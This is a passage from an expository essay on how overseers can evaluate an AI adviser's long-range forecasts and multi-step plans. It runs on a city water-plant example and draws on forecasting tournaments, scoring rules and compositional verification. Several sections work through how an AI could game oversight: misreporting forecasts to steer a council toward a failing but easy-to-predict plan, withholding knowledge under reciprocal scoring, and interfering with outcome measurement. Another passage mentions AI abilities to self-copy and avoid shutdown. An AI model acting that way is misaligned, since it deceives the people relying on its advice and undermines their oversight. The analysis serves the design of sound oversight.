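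A separate team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding them. This was difficult, and some of the questions differed somewhat from what the expert had in mind. For example, one expert had named the arrival of an AI that plans and understands its strategic position, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The team's question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed. Asking him would settle that question, but he could be wrong about whether the AI exists.

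Eight superforecasters rated each of the 75 questions in about a minute, and the researchers used these ratings, among other criteria, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained. Eleven AI specialists rated smaller selections. The table gives the average share of the uncertainty about extinction that each group expected an answer to remove.

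| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think pathogens that could end humanity will soon be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
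| No AI is both highly capable and reliably does what its developers intend | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes a strict version of the Turing test (from a forecasting platform) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods a year on their own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from the interviews with ten AI questions that had attracted the most users on two public forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions due from 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and raters, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

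The ninefold gap is between two small numbers. The interview questions due by 2030 removed about 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, while the platform questions removed little more than 0.1%. The comparison also somewhat favored the interview questions, because some were short-listed for the high ratings the same superforecasters had given them, and the writers had adjusted thresholds to make answers more informative. Platform users mostly pick questions that interest them for their own sake. The study suggests that an overseer gets better near-term tests by asking people what would change their minds than by tracking what people are already discussing. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting any one of those tests to settle a question decades away.

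Forecasters also disagreed much more than the averages suggest. The high score for the question about AI systems that stop people from voting or using their money came mostly from one superforecaster, who expected the answer to remove 25% of the uncertainty. This person thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Futures in which it happened therefore accounted for 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the total risk this person saw. The other seven superforecasters expected the answer to remove about 0.5% of the uncertainty on average. None of the differences between individual questions were statistically significant.

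### Reading the same result in opposite ways

Superforecasters and specialists sometimes disagreed about whether an answer would be good or bad news. If nobody has built a capable and reliably obedient AI by 2070, the specialists would on average raise their risk estimates to 1.5 times the earlier level, while the superforecasters would lower theirs to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without such an AI in 2070 probably has no very capable AI at all.

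In a council's water plan, for example, low demand in the first year after plant A closes might mean that residents have learned to save water, or that businesses have begun to leave because they don't trust the supply. If the council decides what the figure means only after seeing it, supporters and opponents of the closure will each find a reading that suits them. It would be better to write down beforehand which figure would count against the plan, and how strongly.

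A result can also change what people do. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study, one reader asked why specialists thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning incident as without one. An incident is a sign that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk. A forecaster has to weigh both effects, and the reader thought it far from obvious which was larger. Similarly, a dry spring is evidence of a coming drought, but if it leads the city to ration water early, the city may get through the next few years better than if the spring had been wet.

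Several answers together can move a forecast much further than one. The researchers asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of answers to their four top-rated questions, two due in 2030 and two in 2050. Their average estimate of the extinction risk would be 10.7 times its original value if all four events happened, and about 0.3 times the original if none did. Answers have to be judged together because the evidence they provide can overlap. Two springs of low river levels and two springs of low reservoir levels are nearly the same evidence, so a council that counted them separately would become too alarmed.

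How informative a question is may also depend on when it resolves. The specialists expected questions due by 2030 to remove 0.63% of their uncertainty on average and later ones to remove 5.9%. The difference held when the researchers left out any single question or person. The superforecasters saw little difference (1.2% and 1.5%). If the specialists are right, the most informative results tend to arrive after the decision.

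### Two groups and a gap of 20 points

A near-term question can also help when two advisers disagree, if its answer would bring their views closer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for such questions, or cruxes, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (including extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists, and the 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and proposed questions that would mostly be settled by 2030.

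The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments weren't the reason. The gap doesn't seem to have persisted through lack of effort or understanding. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

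One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because AI would have progressed for several more years without these abilities appearing.

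For the median pair of participants, one from each group, the gap was 22.7 percentage points. Settling one of the top questions in 2030 was expected to close about 1.2 of those points, or roughly 5% of the gap. This isn't an estimate of the combined effect of all the 2030 questions. Nineteen such questions would appear to close the whole gap, but only if their answers were unrelated, and an AI that can copy itself would probably also do well on other tests of dangerous abilities. The researchers didn't measure how the answers were related.

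The figure is small partly because the two groups expected similar things for a long time to come. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, to AI having some severely bad effect on humanity within a thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The world in 2030 could therefore look much the same whichever group is right.

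There is also a more general reason. If answering some question would bring two people's views much closer together whatever the answer, they would probably not disagree so much today. The institute makes this point itself, but it also thinks there may be better questions than the ones it found.

The two groups usually found different questions most informative. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how well research on controlling AI would go, and the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The near-term effects of AI on the economy, though often debated, didn't help either group much. Both groups found it highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds over time. That may be sensible, since peers will have seen evidence and thought about it, but it isn't an independent check if those peers are also waiting to see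 whether others change their minds.

For the water plan, two hydrologists may disagree about the ten-year risk of drought but both expect normal river flow next spring. The council could ask each to name a result within the next year that would change their estimate, and by how much. If the changes would be tiny, waiting a year would provide little information about the drought risk, though the delay may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as allowing time for a load test at plant B.

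### Which questions have answers so far

Most questions from the two groups' project are due in 2030, so in October 2026 it is too early to say which group had the more accurate view of the near future. All the platform questions in the conditional trees study are due in 2027 or later. Some of these questions can be settled early, but usually only as yes, because a no isn't final until the deadline. The early answers will therefore include a disproportionate share of yeses, and a question that is still open is weak evidence for no.

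An earlier tournament has more results. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months, with rewards for good ones, but neither group persuaded the other much. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. In a 2025 review of the short-term questions, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

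The specialists were less wrong about the Olympiad, which is some reason to take their view of how fast AI will progress more seriously. It is a weaker reason to accept their estimate of extinction risk, because that also depends on what aims AI systems will have, how hard it is to kill everyone and how governments will respond. A mathematics competition has little bearing on any of these.

The value-of-information figures are forecasts of how much people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether the forecasters did so as they said they would. There is already some reason to doubt it, because the superforecasters' average extinction estimate rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in the spring of 2024, although the later average covers only seven of the original eight. Two of the seven roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the other five didn't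 change theirs. The researchers think the two may have been responding to events in those months, or to the exercise of thinking through combinations of answers.

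## When the decisive claim is a forecast

Suppose that closing plant A for good would save the city $60 million over ten years, but a severe drought without the plant would cost it $500 million. If the council wants the best average financial result, it should close the plant only if the chance of such a drought within ten years is below the break-even point of 60/500, or 12%.

One hydrologist, the optimist, puts the drought risk at 1% a year. Another, the pessimist, puts it at 3%. If the years are independent, an annual risk of *f* adds up over *T* years to

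1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Over ten years, a decline of 1% a year adds up to 9.6%, and a decline of 3% a year adds up to 26%. So even if everyone agrees about the pumps, the mains and the contract, the council should close plant A if it believes the optimist and keep it if it believes the pessimist.

Old river records help only to a limited extent. A fifty-year record without a severe drought has a 61% chance of occurring if the optimist is right and a 22% chance if the pessimist is, so it favours the optimist by less than three to one. A council that initially thought the two equally likely to be right would still put the ten-year risk at about 14% after seeing that record. A hundred years without a severe drought would lower the estimate to 11.5%, just below the break-even point, but the river may have behaved differently a century ago.

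More precisely, a forecast is residual if it is a leaf claim about the future and no check available before the decision could move its probability across the point where the decision changes. So whether a forecast is residual depends on the decision and its deadline as well as on the river. A hydrologist who starts at 20% might go down to 10% if the river stayed high enough over the next two springs. Her forecast is residual for a council that votes next month, but not for one that can wait two years. A check that could only move her from 20% to 15% wouldn't change either council's decision, because both figures are above the 12% threshold.

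Some residual forecasts cause no trouble. If every competent adviser put the drought risk above 40%, the council would keep plant A. The case above is hard because the advisers start on opposite sides of the break-even point and no check would move either of them across it.

### Trusting a forecaster's record

An overseer who can't check a forecast may still be able to check the forecaster's track record. Someone who predicts monthly rainfall soon builds one, but the council can rely on it for long-range forecasts only if short-range skill carries over. Old long-range forecasts could test this, but Open Philanthropy points out that many are too imprecise to score. Others may depend on figures that nobody reliably collects any more.

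The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022 and published the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

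They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Topic | Years ahead | Same forecast for every case | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
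| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The third column shows the score for forecasting every case at the true overall rate of change, a rate nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on nuclear weapons easily beat that score over 25 years. On average they gave a 72% chance to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists on borders had no advantage over anyone else.

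These results are some evidence that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless. Tetlock had been close to thinking it was hopeless. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Sempere quotes a 2015 passage where Tetlock wrote that nobody had shown they could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and occasional lucky hits.

But only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they say the questions were easy and the period was calm. A council also can't know whether drought risk is more like nuclear weapons, where special knowledge helped, or more like borders, where it didn't.

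Rare events cause a further problem. In a year without a severe drought, the optimist's Brier score is 0.0001 and the pessimist's is 0.0009. In a drought year, the optimist scores 0.98 and the pessimist 0.94. A single drought therefore cancels the lead that the optimist builds over 49 quiet years. Yet even if the pessimist is right, 74% of decades will have no severe drought, and the optimist will have the better record after each of them. Sempere similarly warns that predicting no change may work well for a long time before it fails. He adds that forecasters who learn to expect slow change from short questions may also expect it on long questions, where it could mislead them.

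Even a complete record of what happened can't show what the risk was. Tetlock and colleagues say we will never know whether the annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would be a 28% chance of 25 years without a war.

The more accurate forecaster may not give the better advice, either. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, simulated a manager setting fixed levels of fishing for herring and striped bass while conserving the cormorants that also eat herring. One model forecast the numbers of bass and cormorants accurately, but a manager who followed it achieved only 38% of the possible benefit. Both populations fell just as the model predicted, so the manager had no reason to doubt it. A much less accurate model led to nearly the best possible result. Boettiger doesn't claim to know how often this happens outside simulations.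 But a river model could forecast ordinary years very well and still be badly wrong about severe droughts, which are what matter for plant A.

### The record of AI forecasters

According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), leading models in 2024 had a Brier score of about 0.136 on a public benchmark, or 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecasts. Members of the public scored about 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096. Those models are now well out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that AI will match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) still says the gap has narrowed but not closed, though the studies it cites are from 2025.

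An overseer should probably assume that the best AI forecasters are now close to the best people on short-range, well-defined questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* acknowledges that it is still unknown whether this skill extends to long-range questions.

Researchers can look up forecasts that people made in 1997, but they would have to put old questions to an AI now, and its training data probably includes the outcomes. A model that correctly "predicts" the droughts of the 2010s may be reproducing what was in that data. Researchers could avoid this by training a model only on older text, but the council couldn't learn much from its record about a newer model trained on recent text as well.

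### Paying forecasters before the answer arrives

Someone whose reward depends on an event ten years away has little reason to work hard on the question today. Prediction markets have this problem because traders must tie up their money until the question resolves. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes simulated markets with AI traders, in which prices became less accurate when the wait grew from four days to two years. Paying interest on the traders' positions removed about 83% of this loss in accuracy and raised participation from 16.9% to 61.6%, compared with 74.9% in the four-day market. Interest gives traders a reason to participate, but they still need to know something about the event to forecast it well.

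Reciprocal scoring makes it possible to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. They pay each forecaster according to how close the forecast is to the other team's median, so they can pay as soon as both teams have answered. If the forecasters all expect one another to work hard and answer honestly, each can best predict the other team's median by looking for the true answer.

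The forecasters might instead settle on an answer that takes no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who each win a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could win by all doing careful research and saying 500 million, or by all saying zero without doing any research. Careful research is the only stable outcome if one of them always works hard, the others know it, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number.

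Forecasters also have a reason to ignore whatever the other team doesn't know. If one engineer remembers that the river gauge once gave false readings, she can expect a better score if she leaves that out of her forecast, unless someone on the other team is likely to know it too. Larger teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But a much more capable AI might know things that nobody on the other team could find, and reciprocal scoring would reward it for leaving those things out of its forecast.

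In one experiment, 1,284 members of the public answered ten forecasting questions whose outcomes would be known in under four weeks. People rewarded for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such reward. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for predicting the outcomes.

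A second study was closer to the council's problem. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with no change in policy and under each of 13 possible policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but both underestimated deaths with no change in policy. Their median estimate for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the real figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had recorded nearly three times that many by the end of September.

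Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that measures based on agreement are "imperfect proxies" for accuracy. They suggest asking forecasters to predict both the distant event, which can be scored later, and what other forecasters will say about it, which can be scored now. The council could do this with human hydrologists. It would learn less from two copies of one AI, which would probably agree closely because they share their training. As with the human-judgment oracle in debate, the early score would measure only what the judges believe about the river.

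### Looking for contradictions

Some mistakes show up as soon as a forecaster answers several related questions. Suppose an AI gives a 10% chance of a severe drought within ten years, a 6% chance that the first one comes in the first five years, and an 8% chance that it comes in the next five. The last two numbers add up to 14%, so at least one of the three is wrong. Someone could exploit this by buying a ticket from the AI for $10 that pays $100 if there is a drought within ten years, and selling it matching tickets on the two five-year forecasts for $6 and $8. The payouts would cancel out, leaving a certain profit of $4.

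Tetlock and colleagues tested whether people's 10-year and 25-year forecasts were consistent with their own five-year forecasts. They used the same compounding formula as above and found an average gap of 8 percentage points. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more raised it for longer periods by less than the formula implied. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate on their topic. This suggests consistency and accuracy may go together, though the formula assumes a constant annual risk, and a forecaster could have good reasons to expect the risk to change.

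An overseer can ask separate copies of an AI thousands of related questions, so that no copy can adjust its answers to fit the others. If the answers conflict, the overseer has good reason not to rely on them. But consistent answers don't settle the dispute about plant A. The optimist says 1% a year and 9.6% over ten years, the pessimist says 3% and 26%, and both pairs of estimates are consistent. And if developers train an AI to avoid contradictions, its consistency will become weaker evidence of accuracy.

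Two forecasters can also agree for opposite reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine one person in 1997 who thinks North Korea has only a 20% chance of surviving the next ten years but a 90% chance of becoming a nuclear power if it does. Another gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of becoming a nuclear power if it does. Both therefore see an 18% chance that North Korea will survive and become a nuclear power. That chance would be 81% if the higher estimate were right on both questions, and 4% if the lower one were. The overseer can discover the disagreement only by asking about the assumptions behind the forecasts.

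### Judging the assumptions behind a forecast

Christiano has proposed a way to do this with AI, which he calls learning the prior. An AI that learns to predict short-range events may do so using assumptions that no person would accept, and these could fail over longer periods. Under his proposal, people don't judge the long-range forecast directly. They judge a written set of background assumptions, *z*, and the AI searches for the set with the highest score:

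score(*z*) = log P(*z*) + log P(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *z*) + … + log P(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ, *z*)

Here P(*z*) is how plausible people find the assumptions *z* before looking at the data. Each later term is how strongly people who accept *z* would have expected the observed result *y* in a past situation *x*. After the search, people make the long-range forecast themselves, taking the winning assumptions as given.

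Suppose people initially give a 70% chance that the river's average flow is steady and a 30% chance that it is falling. The past 30 years of measurements are ten times as probable if the flow is falling as if it is steady. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for a steady flow and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for a falling one, so a falling flow is now about four times as probable as a steady one. People would then estimate the yearly chance of a severe drought on a river with a falling flow, perhaps 3%.

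This gives the overseer something better to argue about than a bare number. A hydrologist can look for the cause of a falling flow, for example by counting new wells upstream. But the forecast itself remains unchecked. Under a third set of assumptions, the flow might stay steady until farms upstream start taking more water in 2031. That scenario fits the past measurements exactly as well as a permanently steady flow does, so hydrologists can choose between the two only by relying on their initial opinions, which may be what they disagree about.

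A realistic set of assumptions could also be far too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggests using amplification or debate to help people work with it, but an omission or a flaw that nobody can locate could then spoil the assumptions, just as it could spoil a plan.

### Forecasts about the plan that loses

The council will learn whether the drought forecast was right whatever it decides about plant A, but it can test a forecast of how the city would cope without the plant only by closing it. If it keeps the plant because an adviser predicted disaster, nobody will find out whether the adviser was right.

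This lets advisers cheat. Suppose an AI privately thinks that closing plant A has an 80% chance of success and that building a cheap pipeline has a 5% chance. The council will pick whichever plan the AI rates higher, then give the AI a Brier score, where lower is better, for its forecast about that plan. If the AI answers honestly, the council closes plant A and the AI's expected score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If it claims that closure has no chance, the council builds the pipeline, and the AI's honest 5% forecast for the pipeline has an expected score of only 0.0475. The AI scores better by getting the council to choose a plan that will almost certainly fail, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict.

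The council could prevent this by sometimes choosing at random. For example, it could carry out the better-looking plan 99% of the time and the other plan 1% of the time, and multiply the AI's score by 100 whenever it carries out the other plan. The AI's expected score then depends equally on both forecasts, so honesty is its best strategy. This could work for a company that makes thousands of small decisions a day, but no council would let a random draw decide whether to demolish a water plant.

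A decision scoring rule doesn't need a lottery. The adviser recommends one plan and predicts how well it will go, and the council pays according to both the prediction and the result. Let *m* be the predicted chance of success and let *u* be 1 for success and 0 for failure. One such rule pays

2*mu* − *m*²

If the true chance of success is *q*, the average payment is 2*mq* − *m*², which equals *q*² − (*m* − *q*)². The adviser earns most by reporting *m* = *q*, which gives an average payment of *q*². That is 0.64 for closing plant A and 0.0025 for the pipeline, so the adviser earns most by recommending the better plan and reporting its chances honestly.

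The rule doesn't require a forecast for the rejected plan, so the council learns which plan the adviser prefers but not by how much. It also pays the adviser only once the result is known, which could be ten years after the decision. An AI that cares about the payment would have a reason to interfere with how the council measures success. The rule also gives advisers only a reason to be honest, so if the optimist and the pessimist are both honest, the council still has to choose between them.

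Even honest forecasts can mislead if the council asks the wrong question. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die if the government requires masks and how many if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes masks save lives might still give the higher number for the mask requirement, because governments are more likely to impose one when an outbreak is severe. Similarly, the chance of a water shortage "if the council closes plant A" may look low because councils tend to close plants when rivers are high. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. The council could likewise ask how likely a shortage would be if it closed plant A tomorrow and nothing else changed.

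Later studies of similar decisions elsewhere can provide a rough check on forecasts about policies that nobody adopted. The forecasters in the COVID-19 study expected a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people to do relatively little, and a later study of European regions found the same. They also rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The policies in these studies differed slightly from those in the forecasts, and the evidence came too late for the decisions of August 2020.

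### Needing the forecast less

All these methods try to give the council a better drought forecast. It may do better to look for an option that is good whichever hydrologist is right. Suppose that mothballing plant A costs $15 million over ten years and that engineers can restart it before a drought does any damage. Mothballing then saves $60 million − $15 million = $45 million for certain. Compared with keeping plant A running, the average results are roughly as follows:

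| Option | If the ten-year drought risk is 9.6% | If it is 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Close plant A for good | Gain of $12 million | Loss of $70 million |
| Mothball plant A | Gain of $45 million | Gain of $45 million |
| Keep plant A running | No change | No change |

Mothballing beats permanent closure whenever the ten-year risk of a severe drought is above 15/500, or 3%. Both hydrologists put the risk well above that, so they can both recommend mothballing without settling their disagreement. Someone would prefer permanent closure only if they expected a severe drought less than about once in 330 years. Mothballing remains the best option for both hydrologists as long as it costs less than about $48 million. At $50 million, the optimist would prefer permanent closure.

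The plan now depends on whether the plant can be restarted. If the restart fails one time in five when the city needs it, mothballing is still the best option at any ten-year drought risk between 3.75% and 45%, a range that includes both hydrologists' estimates. If it fails half the time, the range shrinks to between 6% and 18%, and the pessimist would rather keep plant A running. If it fails three times out of four, mothballing isn't better than both alternatives at any drought risk. But engineers can test a restart this year, for example by shutting the plant down for a month and seeing how long it takes to get water from it again.

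Mothballing, which Assumption-Based Planning calls a hedging action, also changes which forecasts the city needs. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modelled decision-makers who can adjust their plans as new information arrives. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), accurate short-range predictions are much more valuable than long-range ones when adjustments are cheap, and this can still be true when they are fairly expensive. A farmer who can plant only once a year needs to know about the whole season, but a city with a mothballed plant mostly needs to know, in time to restart the plant, whether the river will run low in the next few months.

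People can also check short-range forecasts often and learn from their mistakes. The American Economic Association notes that five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. Karger and colleagues similarly expect the most useful forecasters of catastrophic risks to be people who keep updating their short-range estimates and so help others make small policy changes in time, rather than people who can see decades ahead.

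Millner and Heyen's model is simplified, and it helps only if the council can still change course after the first signs of trouble. The council can't do that if it has sold the site, or if closing plant A means giving up a licence that the state won't issue again. Hedging also fails if the river could fall from normal to dangerous in six weeks and the restart takes three months. Some choices can't be hedged at all because every option rules out the others, such as whether a valley should hold a reservoir or a town.

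When there is no hedge, the council can still average the two forecasts, 9.6% and 26%. The result is about 18%, which is above the break-even point and favours keeping plant A. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, averages of enough people's forecasts were more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, and averaging helped most for 25-year forecasts. But two hydrologists are a very small group, and averaging can't correct a mistake they both make.

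The two possible errors also differ in how easily the council can undo them. If it keeps plant A running for another year, it gives up about $6 million in savings but can still close the plant later. If it demolishes the plant, it can't reopen it. That is a reason to wait when the forecasts are close to the break-even point. The argument for waiting is much weaker if plant A needs an expensive refit this year to keep running.

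## Risks that arise only when steps act together

Keeping plant A open for another year would also give the council time to read the rest of its AI's proposal. Closing plant A might be only one of 20 steps in a ten-year water plan. Even if every step is sensible on its own, two of them may together cause harm that neither would cause alone. This is an interaction risk, and it can make a sufficiency claim false even when every claim about a single step is true.

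The simplest interactions occur when several steps use up the same resource. The city's three sources can supply 200 units of water a day, and it needs 100. Closing plant A would leave 130 units, and ending the county contract would leave 150. An engineer reviewing the closure and a lawyer reviewing the contract could both correctly report that the city would still have more water than it needs. If the council did both, the city would have 80 units, 20 fewer than it needs.

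Several steps can also depend on the same hidden cause. Suppose plant B and the county take their water from the same river, but the river appears in neither B's records nor the contract. If plant A has closed and the river falls by 40%, the supply drops from 130 units to 78. If the county had a separate source, the supply would drop only to 98, and residents could probably make up the difference by watering their gardens less. A reviewer who thinks the two sources are independent will also underestimate the chance of both running low in the same year.

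Steps can also interact by changing what people do. Suppose the plan also cuts water charges, and a bottling company responds by building a factory that raises the city's needs to 140 units. The three existing sources could supply that, but without plant A the city has only 130. A reviewer who assumes the city will keep needing 100 units will approve both the closure and the lower charges.

These examples need different kinds of knowledge. The supply figures are already in the city's files, and someone only has to add them up. The shared river is a present fact that a reviewer could discover by asking the right question. But the factory requires a forecast about a company that may not have decided yet what it will do.

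### Steps that undo each other

Computer scientists ran into a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when planning programs split a goal into subgoals and worked on them one at a time. Gerald Sussman described a puzzle, now called the Sussman anomaly, that defeats this approach. A green block and a red block stand on a table, and a blue block sits on the red one. The program can move one block at a time and must build a tower with red on green and green on blue.

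If the program starts with "red on green", it moves the blue block to the table and puts red on green, but then it can't put green on blue without taking red off. If it starts with "green on blue", it puts green on blue immediately, which leaves red trapped at the bottom. The solution is to move blue to the table, then green onto blue, then red onto green. The program can find this solution only by working on both subgoals at once.

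Later planning programs keep a record of why each step is in the plan. Each action has a list of the conditions it needs and the conditions it changes. If one step makes a condition true and a later step needs it, the program records a causal link between them. Any other step that would make the condition false between those two is a threat to the link, and the program tries to move it before the first step or after the second.

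Suppose engineers must shut plant B for a month to refit its pumps, and need plant A running in the meantime. Closing A before the refit is over would threaten the condition "plant A is running", so the program would schedule A's closure for afterwards.

This check compares one step with one link at a time. If a plan's conditions can only be true or false, the check misses the combination that leaves 80 units, because neither closing A nor ending the contract alone makes "the city has enough water" false. To catch it, the program would have to keep a running total of the supply.

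*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result about AI agents. Two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it when they combine their capabilities, so designing each component carefully doesn't guarantee a safe system. The smallest example has three capabilities, two of which produce the forbidden one when an agent has both. A diagram that links capabilities in pairs can't represent this joint requirement.

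Neither kind of program would notice the shared river or the bottling factory unless someone had entered it.

### Promises that depend on other promises

Assume-guarantee reasoning makes people write such dependencies down. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each part of a system comes with a guarantee about what it will do and an assumption about its surroundings. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes this as a triple:

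⟨assumption⟩ part ⟨guarantee⟩

The triple is true if every system that contains the part and satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. In the simplest rule for two parts, if one part satisfies the guarantee under an assumption, and the other satisfies that assumption without any assumption of its own, then the two together satisfy the guarantee.

For the closure of plant A, the guarantee might be "the city will have at least 100 units a day", and the assumption might be "B supplies 80 and the county at least 20". Comparing this assumption with the proposal to end the contract shows the conflict. To express the other two dangers, a hydrologist could add "the river stays above a set level", and an economist could add "the city needs no more than 130 units".

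But someone has to think of these assumptions. *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017), a review of the field, notes that users have traditionally written them by hand, which has strongly limited the method in practice. An AI could draft them much faster, but a missing assumption is as easy to overlook as a missing subclaim.

The simplest rule also doesn't allow circular reasoning. Suppose plant B is guaranteed to run as long as the county's power station sends it electricity, and the power station is guaranteed to send electricity as long as B sends it cooling water. Both guarantees hold whether everything is running or everything has stopped, so together they don't establish that the city will get any water.

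Circular reasoning is sometimes valid when each step depends only on earlier events. If both plants are running today, and each will run on any day after the other has run, then both will keep running. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) proves a circular rule for one class of partly random systems. Long chains of mutual dependence are harder to handle, according to the 2017 review, and a city's plan may contain several, since water, power, housing and tax revenue all depend on one another.

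If the council instead keeps a list of approved steps that it can combine freely, the list will either allow an unsafe combination or rule out a safe one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list of AI agents can guarantee that two agents are safe together if and only if both are on it, and the same argument applies to the water plan. Closing plant A and ending the contract are each safe in combination with renewing the pipes, so all three steps must be on the list. But the list then allows the council to close A and end the contract, which is unsafe. If the council removes either step, it also rules out that step's safe combination with renewing the pipes.

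### What a single run cannot show

Software engineers call one complete course of events a run, or trace, and many rules concern one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. A checker that remembers earlier actions would catch a violation, but one that looks at each action separately would miss it, because reading and writing are each allowed on their own.

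Other rules, which Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties, concern the whole set of runs. Their example is a limit of one second on the average response time across all runs. One slow run doesn't break this rule if the others are fast enough, so checking each run separately can't show whether the rule holds.

Some rules can be checked only across many simulated runs, such as "Over all the decades that might follow, the city should run short on fewer than five days on average." The effect of a shared river also shows up only across many runs. In one simulated decade, plant B and the county might run short in the same month by coincidence, so someone has to compare a large number of decades to see that they nearly always run short together.

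Hyperproperties raise another problem for a council that approves a plan in outline, because a more detailed version can violate one while doing only what the outline allowed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may print 0, 1 or a secret digit that is itself 0 or 1. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A more detailed version could always print the secret, which the original allowed, and so reveal it.

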